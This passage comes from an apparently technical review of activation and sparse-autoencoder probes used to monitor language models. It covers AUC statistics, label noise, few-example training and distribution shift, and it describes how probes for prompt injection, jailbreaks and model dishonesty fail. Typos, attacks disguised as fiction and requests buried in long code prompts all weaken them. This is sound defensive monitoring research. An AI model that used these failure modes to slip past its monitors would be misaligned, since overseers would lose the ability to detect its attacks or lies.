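The comparison in the second row changes two things at once. The SAE probe uses latents from every token, while the baseline uses only the raw activations at the last token. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the last-token baseline has an AUC of 0.72 and the pooled SAE probe has 0.79, but an attention-pooled probe on the raw activations has 0.81. Most or all of the SAE probe's gain may therefore come from reading every token rather than from the latents.

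Bricken and colleagues also pooled their baseline, but they used the coordinate-wise maximum, which Kantamneni and colleagues object to. The maximum suits latents better, because a high latent value often means that some token expresses a concept. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

The win rates come from few datasets. The paper describes a sample of 60, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Stronger baselines therefore reduced the number of wins from 9 to 4, and the 95% interval for the final win rate runs from about 3% to 20%. The last-token baseline also had an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets, which left SAE probes little room to win. The low win rate shows that SAE probes rarely help, but it doesn't show that they are much worse than the baselines.

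### Shortcuts and wrong labels

A detector can score well on a dataset without detecting the concept the dataset is meant to test. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

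It takes only a moderate imbalance to produce such a score. If a cue is either present or absent, and occurs in a share $a$ of positives and $b$ of negatives, then its AUC is

$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

If 80% of machine-written texts and 20% of human ones ended with a full stop, a detector that checked only for that full stop would have an AUC of 0.80. Last-token probes are especially vulnerable to this shortcut because they read the activation at the final token, where the difference occurs. Removing the final punctuation from every text and testing again would show how much a detector depends on it.

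Several datasets can share the same shortcut. A single latent had AUCs between 0.988 and 0.991 on three datasets about different news topics. Its automatically written description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it classified the texts by length. Someone who saw only the three AUCs might take them as independent evidence that the latent detects news topics.

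A different problem is that wrong labels can count a detector's correct outputs as errors. CoLA is a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected its ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the latent's apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences, such as "He will can go", that CoLA labels as grammatical.

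They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences. Their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students had disagreed with 13%. The higher figure may partly reflect the prompt. In the earlier post's version of the experiment, the prompt also asked about punctuation, and the researchers noted that the results depended on its wording.

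To see how much this could matter, suppose that a share $e$ of the labels in each class is wrong at random and that a detector identifies the true class perfectly. In a random pair of one labelled positive and one labelled negative, there are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability $(1-e)^2$, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- One label is wrong, with probability $2e(1-e)$. Both texts are then in the same true class, so the detector gets the order right half the time.
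- Both labels are wrong, with probability $e^2$, and the detector's order counts as an error.

The AUC is therefore $(1-e)^2 + e(1-e) = 1-e$. A perfect detector would score 0.87 with 13% wrong labels and 0.75 with 25%. If the annotators made systematic mistakes, a probe that learned to copy them could score higher than the perfect detector. A difference of 0.01 between two methods on such a dataset is very weak evidence that one is better.

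The latent matched the language models' judgments more often than logistic regression did on the sentences where those judgments differed from the original labels. But the latent and logistic regression had about the same accuracy on all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate where the judgments and the original labels agreed. This result doesn't show that the latent is a better grammar detector overall.

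Logistic regression could also find both dataset problems. The sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently called ungrammatical included some with clear errors. When the researchers ran the probe for machine-written text over a large collection of other texts, it responded most to punctuation. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say the problems were still considerably easier to find with SAEs, because tools for inspecting latents already exist. They add that their method for inspecting the baseline might miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important cue.

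### The case for SAE probes

Kantamneni and colleagues note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect set of latents might give a probe only a small advantage, so they don't present their result as a general verdict on SAEs. A commenter on the follow-up post similarly argued that an ideal SAE would be very valuable for working out how a model computes its answers, but could still perform worse in this kind of comparison. SAEs can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, while supervised probes need someone to choose a concept and label examples of it.

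Another objection is that the researchers used layer 20 for every dataset because the baselines did best there. A concept might correspond to a few clear latents at one layer but only to many weak cues at another. A probe on all the coordinates can combine the weak cues, while one restricted to 16 latents can't. Adding every method at several layers to the quiver would test this. Someone replying in the discussion accepted that the choice favoured the baselines but expected the effect to be small.

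Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for SAE probes, which beat baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over all tokens, used every latent instead of a selected few, and replaced each value with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their baselines used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same kind of threshold in their pooling experiment, it made SAE probes worse.

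Pooling alone may not explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that both groups examined pooling. Finding the cause would require an experiment that keeps the model, data, classifier and way of choosing latents the same.

SAEs may also improve. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduces a design that transforms the activations before looking for latents. This design beat both earlier SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, but gained only marginally on the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. Those marginal gains are weak support for the claim by Delafrooz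 Noroozi and colleagues that improved SAEs, including theirs, have answered the earlier objections.

Some users may accept lower accuracy in return for a probe they can understand. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemma models, an SAE probe was less accurate than a probe on raw activations, but it was much easier to see what the SAE probe relied on because its weights were close to zero for all but a handful of latents.

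### Reporting results on many datasets

Testing on many datasets produces many numbers, and the average AUC of each method is a poor summary of them. Some datasets are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a consistent difference between two methods. Researchers should instead subtract one method's AUC from the other's on each dataset and analyse the paired differences $d_i$. With $D$ datasets, mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, an approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

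$$\bar d \pm 2\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The pooling experiment is a real example. Its results table gives the AUCs of the last-token baseline and the attention-pooled probe on the same 46 datasets. The differences below are the attention-pooled AUC minus the last-token AUC.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.006 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −0.002 to +0.013 |
| Median difference | 0.000 |
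| Wins, ties and losses | 18, 7 and 21 |
| Largest gain | +0.092 |
| Largest loss | −0.031 |

Without pairing, the interval would be about five times as wide, because the AUCs themselves range from about 0.6 to 1.

Attention pooling has the higher average, but it loses on more datasets than it wins. Its advantage comes from five datasets, including two about emotions in tweets and one about whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. On the other 41, it does slightly worse on average. Someone who tested only on tweets would strongly recommend attention pooling, while someone who tested only on whether a person is a singer, where it had its largest loss, would advise against it. A team with validation data for its own task should try both methods.

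A win rate is easy to understand but ignores the size of each win. It also depends on how researchers count ties, which are common when both methods have an AUC near 1. A few large differences, on the other hand, can dominate the mean. Reporting both, along with the number of ties, makes it easier to notice results like this one.

The worst case matters to a team that plans to use one method for many concepts, because a method with a good average may still fail to detect one of them, such as cyber-attacks. But the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly bad luck, especially on a small test set, so it needs its own confidence interval. The highest score is likely to be partly good luck for the same reason. If two methods are equally good on all of 113 datasets, significance tests at the 5% level will still show a difference on about six of them.

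The interval for the mean also assumes that the datasets are independent. In 21 of the 113 datasets, the task is to detect a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". A method that does well on one of these is likely to do well on the others, so they provide less evidence than 21 unrelated datasets would. They also make up 19% of the average, although few users need a detector for two-word phrases. Researchers can average within each group of similar datasets and then across groups. To get an interval, they can repeatedly draw whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculate the average each time.

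Results also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE, because different seeds produce different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trains five SAEs of each type with different seeds and averages their accuracy over four datasets. It also compares its probes with a probe on 20 randomly chosen active latents, which shows how much the choice of latents adds to accuracy, and with a probe on the full activation, which shows how much accuracy is lost by using the SAE.

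## Performance with few, rare or mislabelled examples

Most of the comparisons so far gave each method hundreds of labelled examples. A team that wants to detect a rare behaviour may have only a handful, and a method that performs only as well as the others with 1,000 examples could still be much better with ten.

### Learning curves and the label budget

A learning curve shows how a method's test score depends on the number $n$ of labelled examples used to build the detector:

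$$L(n) = \mathbb{E}_{S:\,|S|=n}\big[\text{AUC}^{\text{test}}(\text{detector built from } S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random set of $n$ labelled examples, and the average is over many such sets. Comparing two methods' curves at the same AUC shows how many fewer labels one needs than the other. For example, one method might reach an AUC of 0.85 with 20 examples while another needs 80.

The count of labelled examples should include every label that influenced the detector. If a team trains a probe on 20 examples, tunes its settings on another 10 and uses 10 more to pick a layer or an SAE latent, the team should plot the result at $n = 40$. Plotting it at 20 would make the method seem to need half as many labels as it did. Test examples don't count, since they are used only to measure performance.

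Kantamneni and colleagues draw their validation examples from the $n$ labelled examples. They hold out 20% when $n$ is above 128 and use cross-validation when it is from 4 to 128. With two or three examples, there are too few to hold any out, so they choose the settings that do best on the training data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, by Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim at the research organisation FAR.AI, fixes all settings in advance for its main results, so these need no validation examples. But an appendix gives curves for tuned probes without counting the tuning examples, so those curves understate how many labels the probes need. Both studies probe layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but neither counts the labels that Kantamneni and colleagues used to choose that layer.

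Papers should report the number of synthetic examples separately from the number of real ones. If a probe was trained on five real positives and 20 written by a language model, a reader needs both numbers to repeat the experiment.

Each point on the curve also needs several random draws, because with few examples the score depends heavily on which ones are drawn. Suppose the AUC of each of two methods varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between them then has a standard error of 0.14 with one independent draw per method, and 0.045 with ten. Training both methods on the same draws usually reduces this error further.

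### Why few examples give a noisy direction

Suppose the class averages are a distance $\delta$ apart in $d$ dimensions, the variance within each class is 1 in every direction, and a researcher estimates the difference-in-means direction from $m$ examples per class. The error in each coordinate has a variance of $2/m$, so the squared length of the whole error is about $2d/m$. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

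$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/m}}, \qquad \text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $\delta = 2$ and $d = 4{,}096$, as in the earlier example of random directions, the true direction has an AUC of 0.921. The estimated one does much worse:

| Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.539 |
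| 100 | 0.22 | 0.620 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.791 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.901 |

Each coordinate adds only a little error, but there are thousands of coordinates and only one useful direction. Real probes often do far better with ten examples than the formula predicts, partly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Since $d$ and $m$ enter the formula only as the ratio $d/m$, ten examples per class would do as well as 1,000 do in the table if the activations varied in just 41 directions.

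### Can an SAE make up for missing labels?

The calculation suggests why an SAE might help. If one of its latents already matches the concept, the labels are needed only to identify that latent rather than to estimate a direction in thousands of dimensions.

But finding the right latents also takes labels. In the SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim use for Gemma-2-9B, about 408 of 16,384 latents (2.5%) are active at a time. Suppose a researcher has two positive and two negative examples. If each latent were active on a random 2.5% of texts, about ten would be active on both positives and neither negative by chance. It would be hard to tell a relevant latent from these.

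Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the advantage outweighs this difficulty on their 113 datasets. At each of 20 logarithmically spaced training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, they applied the quiver-of-arrows test, which measures whether a researcher who picks methods by validation AUC does better with SAE probes available. Averaged over the datasets, SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any size.

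At the smallest sizes, unlike with plenty of data, the quiver comes close to using an SAE probe by default. Most methods get a perfect validation AUC when there are only a few examples to rank, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. This gives SAE probes many chances to show an advantage with few labels, but it provides little evidence about whether validation scores can identify the datasets where SAE probes would help.

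To test class imbalance, the researchers trained probes at 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positives, and used the same ratio in the test set. The quiver picked SAE probes more often at the extreme ratios, but again with no average gain. These imbalances are mild compared with those in many monitoring problems. A training set of 1,000 texts with 5% positives has 50 positive examples, while a team looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour may have only three.

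### Mislabelled examples

The quiver doesn't work when labels are wrong, because the validation labels are wrong too. The calculation for CoLA, which assumed a perfect detector, extends to a probe whose true AUC is $A$. If someone flips a random share $e$ of the labels in two classes of equal size, the probe will on average score

$$A_{\text{noisy}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

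on the noisy validation set. With 40% of labels flipped, a true difference of 0.05 between two probes shrinks to 0.01, which a small validation set can't detect. With 50% flipped, every probe scores 0.5 on average and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that a researcher with mislabelled data would use whichever method had worked best elsewhere, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, built from 128 latents of a 16,000-latent SAE. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested on the original labels. The SAE probe had the higher test AUC in many individual cases but not on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased. At 50%, neither method can learn anything because the labels no longer depend on the concept.

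Randomly flipped labels are relatively easy for a probe to tolerate because the errors partly cancel out. If annotators instead label every question from a security professional as an attack request, more data labelled the same way will only teach the probe that mistake more reliably.

The experiments on scarcity, imbalance and label noise leave open whether another use of unlabelled knowledge would help. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares ordinary probes with prompted ones, which read the activations after a prompt has directed the model to the task. Prompting made probes significantly more accurate on moderation, question-answering and sentiment tasks. The study's hypothesis was that prompting would help most with little data, because it makes the classes easier to separate. This is consistent with the formula above, in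 which doubling the distance $\delta$ cuts the number of examples needed for a given cosine to a quarter.

### A handful of positives and thousands of negatives

A monitoring team usually lacks only positives. Ordinary traffic supplies as many negatives as it wants, so it can train on five positives and five negatives, or on the same five positives and thousands of negatives. For difference-in-means, the variance of the error in each coordinate is

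$$\frac{1}{m_+} + \frac{1}{m_-}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This is 0.4 with five of each, 0.201 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, and 0.2 with ten of each. Under this simple model, unlimited negatives are worth about as much as doubling a balanced training set, and no number of negatives can do better than that.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the idea on two tasks. The first was detecting spam emails with probes on Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives available. The second was detecting dishonest answers with probes on Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives available. It used MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked neutral questions to find out what it believes and then pressured to say something else. The linear and SAE probes used a weighted loss that gives the two classes equal influence, so with five positives and 1,750 negatives, each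 positive counts 350 times as much as a negative. Without this weighting, a probe could get a low loss by classifying everything as negative.

The table shows how much training with the extra negatives improved on balanced training, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC at 1 to 10 positives. The last two rows show results for the email probes on text messages.

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
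|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gains in AUC almost disappear with 50 or more positive examples, presumably because the direction has little noise left to remove. For dishonesty, though, recall improved about as much with many positives as with few, so a team that needs a low false-positive rate may still benefit when AUC barely improves. On text messages, the extra emails did not clearly help and usually hurt performance, but Tyagi and Heimersheim call those results inconclusive.

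The spam task is also easier than real monitoring. The researchers wanted to test whether probes could detect a property the model already recognises, so they kept only emails that Gemma-2-9B had classified correctly when asked directly. A prompted Gemma therefore makes no mistakes on these emails, and a team with this problem would not need a probe. The dishonesty task is closer to the intended use, because a model that lies may also lie when asked whether it is lying.

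### Synthetic positives and larger models

A language model can also write more positives. For the spam task, Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for up to five new ones at a time, with different structures. They rejected batches with duplicates and included the accepted emails in later prompts to help the model avoid repetition.

Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104, averaged over the five best probes. Doubling the number of real positives helped roughly as much. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling worked best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

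The researchers suggest that probes began to learn the style of GPT-4o-mini. Suppose its emails differ from real spam by a fixed shift $b$ in activation space. If synthetic emails bring the total to $u$ times the number of real ones, the average of the positives shifts by

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{u}\right) b$$

The shift is half of $b$ when $u$ is 2 and 95% of $b$ when $u$ is 20. Adding real examples reduces random error, but adding synthetic ones doesn't remove a shift they all share. This fits the finding that heavy use of synthetic data hurt probes based on class averages the most. SAE probes kept improving even at twentyfold augmentation, possibly because they can ignore latents that respond to style.

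Synthetic data will probably be less useful for the rare misbehaviour that motivated the study. Even for spam, which is easy to write, some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. A language model may be unable to write convincing examples of a kind of deception nobody has seen before. Written examples also may not be enough for a probe meant to detect a model's own lies, because the activations have to come from a model that is actually lying.

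The study also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on the spam task. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives, most clearly with ten or fewer, although on text messages the 1.7B model's probe sometimes beat the 4B model's. Each result comes from five random draws and one layer per model, so some of the differences may reflect the choice of layer.

### Regularisation and stable directions

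A probe's settings matter more when examples are scarce. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will usually separate the training data perfectly, and logistic regression then has no best solution. If every example is on the correct side with a score of 1, the loss per example is 0.31. Doubling the weights lowers it to 0.13, and larger weights bring it ever closer to zero. A ridge penalty stops the weights from growing without limit by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss. A weak penalty (small $\lambda$) lets the probe fit noise in the training data. As the penalty gets very strong, the direction of $w$ approaches difference-in-means.

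In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned $\lambda$ separately for each model, layer and concept by trying 100 values on validation data. They first rescaled each activation coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. They used six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets on topics such as sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. In a separate check, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the training data for 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

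They also measured the stability of each method's direction by repeating the training 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and averaging the absolute cosine between every pair of resulting directions. The table gives accuracy at the layer with the best validation score and the median stability over 18 combinations of model and dataset. GCS combines many probes trained on samples of the data, and xRFM is a nonlinear method.

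| Method | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference-in-means | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 0.70 |

Tuning the penalty added 3.1 points of accuracy and made the direction more stable. Many papers report smaller gains for a new kind of probe, so a new method's advantage over an untuned logistic regression can easily disappear once the regression is tuned. The stability of xRFM is not directly comparable with that of the other methods, because its directions are in rescaled coordinates.

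These results come from training on about 64% of each dataset and choosing the penalty on another 16%, not from a handful of examples. A team with three positive examples can't spare any for tuning, which is why Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their penalty in advance. Such a team could tune the penalty on other concepts that have plenty of labels and hope that the same value works.

A dataset can also have fewer independent examples than rows. CounterFact, one of the six datasets, has several statements about the same subject. When Gao and colleagues split it at random, the tuned probe beat xRFM by 1.94 points. When they kept all statements about a subject in the same part of the split, the difference fell to 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. A learning curve for such data should count subjects as well as statements.

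A stable direction can still be wrong. Difference-in-means was the most stable method and the least accurate, and a method that ignored the data and always returned the same direction would score a perfect 1. The baseline score is also high because any two runs share about 80% of their training examples. For difference-in-means, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of about 0.8 even with random labels. Training on two sets that share no examples would be a harder test. In the simple model above, directions from two such sets have an expected cosine of about $\cos^2\theta$, which is only 0.33 with 1,000 examples per class.

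## Tests on data unlike the training data

More examples from one source make a detector's direction less noisy, but they can't show how the detector behaves on text from another source. A team might train a detector on short English questions from security experts, then run it on French conversations, pasted code and messages full of typos. To predict how well it will do there, the team has to test it on data that differs from the training data in the same ways.

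### Six kinds of shift

| What changes | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Requests about phishing | Requests about malware |
| Language | English | French |
| Length | One short question | The same question inside a million tokens of code |
| Format | Tidy single messages | Typing errors, several turns, output from tools |
| Adversarial rewording | Plain requests | Requests disguised as fiction |
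| Model | Activations from one model | Activations from its successor |

The first five change the texts. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the inputs $x$ change but the right label $y$ for any given input does not:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

Researchers who alter texts have to make sure that the labels still apply. If a rewording turns an attack request into a harmless one, a detector that correctly ignores it will appear to have missed an attack. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attack requests as stories, then used a language model to check that the answers were still harmful. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added typing errors to prompts and had a language model compare the answers to the original and altered versions. It classified 94.6% of the pairs as responses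 to the same request.

Adversarial rewording differs from the other shifts because an attacker can search for wording the detector misses. Recall on a fixed set of disguised requests is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will catch disguises that nobody has tried yet.

### Broken rankings and drifting scores

A detector can fail on new data in two ways. Positives may no longer score above negatives, or the ranking may hold while all the scores shift relative to the threshold. Detector A from earlier has negatives distributed as N(0,1) and positives as N(2,1), so a threshold of 2.33 gives it a false-positive rate of 1%.

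| Scores on the new texts | AUC | FPR at old threshold | Recall at old threshold | Recall with threshold reset to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.921 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| All 1 point lower | 0.921 | 0.04% | 9% | 37% |
| All 1 point higher | 0.921 | 9% | 75% | 37% |
| Only positives 1 point lower | 0.760 | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Recall at the old threshold is the same in the second and fourth rows, but moving the threshold can fix the detector only in the second, where AUC is unchanged. Recall alone is misleading in the third row, where it has doubled but false alarms have risen ninefold.

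Researchers can separate the two failures by reporting the false-positive rate and recall at the frozen threshold, then recall again after resetting the threshold on the new data. Resetting requires only negative examples from the new data, but the monitoring team has to notice the shift and know which texts it affects.

Pooling several datasets before calculating AUC mixes the two failures together. Suppose detector A has an AUC of 0.921 on each of two equally large datasets, but all its scores are 3 points higher on the second. Half of the positive–negative pairs now compare texts from different datasets. When the negative comes from the second dataset, it usually outscores the positive. The pooled AUC is

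$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.921) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2-3}{\sqrt 2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2+3}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.77$$

Averaging the two separate AUCs would hide the drift completely, while the pooled AUC makes the detector seem to rank texts badly everywhere.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses a collection of datasets to estimate performance on an unfamiliar one. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, researchers train a detector $f_{-k}$ on all of them except $D_k$, measure it on $D_k$, and repeat for every $k$:

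$$\text{average score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M(f_{-k}, D_k)$$

Here $M$ is any measure, such as AUC. Ordinary cross-validation instead splits the texts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets.

David and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation with testing on held-out datasets, using 29 public datasets with 168,440 texts. Their probes use layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, including prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation but averaged 0.814 on held-out datasets, where the best of five designs reached 0.918.

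| Probe | Average AUC | Pooled AUC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP, mean over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

MultiMax, a design from Kramár and colleagues, scores every token along several learned directions, takes the maximum for each direction and adds the maxima. A different design leads each of the three columns. The attention probe ranks texts best within a dataset, but its scores are hard to compare across datasets, so its pooled AUC is 0.11 lower than its within-dataset AUC. Some of that gap comes from the test procedure, which retrains the probe for each held-out dataset and so may put the scores on different scales. A team that deploys a single probe would avoid that part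 of the gap.

Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both classes, so the AUCs are calculated from those seven. The linear probe's AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.16, which makes their average imprecise. The single-class datasets may also explain why ordinary cross-validation gave such a high score, because a probe can do well by recognising the source if every text from it has the same label.

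At a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% in cross-validation to an average of 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets. David and colleagues reset the threshold on each dataset, so threshold drift can't explain the drop. Recall on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%. It was lowest on AgentDojo, which has only about 50 negatives because 99% of its texts are malicious. That is too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate, but recall was also only 2.4% on BIPIA, which has several hundred negatives.

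The ranking of the designs varies across datasets. The table below shows the share of texts that each of three probes flags at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear, last token | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Direct prompt injections | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 79.0% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool calls | 100% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
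| xLAM | Harmless tool use | 92.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| APIGen-MT | Harmless tool use, several turns | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

The linear probe catches every attack in InjecAgent but also flags 93% of the harmless tool use in xLAM, so it may be reacting to tool use rather than to attacks. Someone who tested only on InjecAgent would choose this probe and miss the problem, because a test set with a single class can't reveal it. Such a test set also can't show whether a probe has stopped ranking attacks above harmless inputs or whether all its scores have drifted. The probes flag almost everything in APIGen-MT, and David and colleagues attribute this to drift, but the dataset contains no attacks, so it can't show whether attacks would still score higher.

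Holding out a dataset doesn't guarantee that the test data differ much from the training data. The paper lists the same source for two of its Python exercise datasets, so when one is held out, very similar texts probably remain in the training data. All five probes classify at least 99% of each dataset correctly. If datasets share a source, a template or an author, evaluators should hold them out together.

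### Typing errors

Much smaller changes can also hurt a probe's performance. David and colleagues added about three common typing mistakes to each prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. The linear probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. They had again reset the threshold, so the drop in recall came from worse ranking of a small share of positive-negative pairs, which are the pairs that matter most to a monitor.

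A typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect shrinks to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. The typos were concentrated near the end of the message, the only place the linear probe reads. An MLP at the same position lost as much recall as the linear probe, while probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point.

When the researchers instead put a typo in every second word, the MLP that averages over all tokens lost 16.8 points of recall, compared with 6.9 for the last-token probe and about 4 for attention and MultiMax. Reading many tokens helps when few are damaged, but a plain average cannot exclude damaged tokens when they occur throughout the text.

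Training on prompts with random typos brought the linear probe's recall on the first test back up to 93.8%. David and colleagues got better results with a simpler fix. They appended about 30 tokens of neutral text to the user's message and retrained the probe to read the activation at the end of that text, well past any typos. This raised recall on prompts with typos to 98.7%. It also raised average recall on the held-out datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%, so it helps with other shifts too, but not nearly enough to offset their effect.

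### Topic, negation and language

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann soon objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance to negated statements. A probe might learn that "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together and so give a high score to "Paris is not the capital of France". Such a probe would rank false negated statements above true ones, which gives an AUC below 0.5. Marks and Tegmark reported more encouraging results in 2024, finding a linear structure that separated true from false statements across several datasets.

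Generalisation depends heavily on a probe's training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict which of two answers to a question is correct. Ordinary linear probes trained on SciQ, a set of science questions, had an AUC of 0.952 on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and probes trained on MMLU had an AUC of 0.988 on SciQ. But probes trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, reached only 0.749 on SciQ and 0.699 on MMLU. Researchers who used only SciQ and MMLU could conclude that they had found a general direction for correctness.

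A detector that seems easy to understand can fail when the language changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. When they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would be too broad for this latent, because it represents the English phrase rather than the idea.

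One comparison of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe with logistic regression used eight shifted datasets. Three used translations, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were deliberately difficult versions of tests of grammar and entailment. Both probes were trained on the original texts and tested on 300 shifted examples per dataset. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

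The probe might do worse on shifted data because it relies on latents unrelated to the task, or because the relevant latents themselves fail under the shift. To test the first explanation, the researchers took three datasets with poor results and had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for an entailment task. These gains are far smaller than the original losses, so irrelevant latents can explain only a little of the problem, and for "living room" the most relevant latent itself failed under the shift.

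### Long prompts and the Gemini detectors

Kramár and colleagues tested detectors for Gemini 2.5 Flash on data that differed in several ways from their training and validation data. They trained the detectors on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The validation data, which they used to set the threshold, contained only short attacks and short ordinary requests that didn't involve code. The test set contained ordinary requests that did involve code, as well as long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones contained an attack request before, after or between large bodies of code.

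With nine error rates per detector, the researchers needed a rule for combining them. They used a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, such as questions about past security incidents. False alarms on ordinary requests have the highest weight because attacks are rare. False alarms on hard negatives have the lowest because occasional ones were judged acceptable.

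The table shows six of the probes and a prompted classifier for comparison.

| Detector | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Published weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
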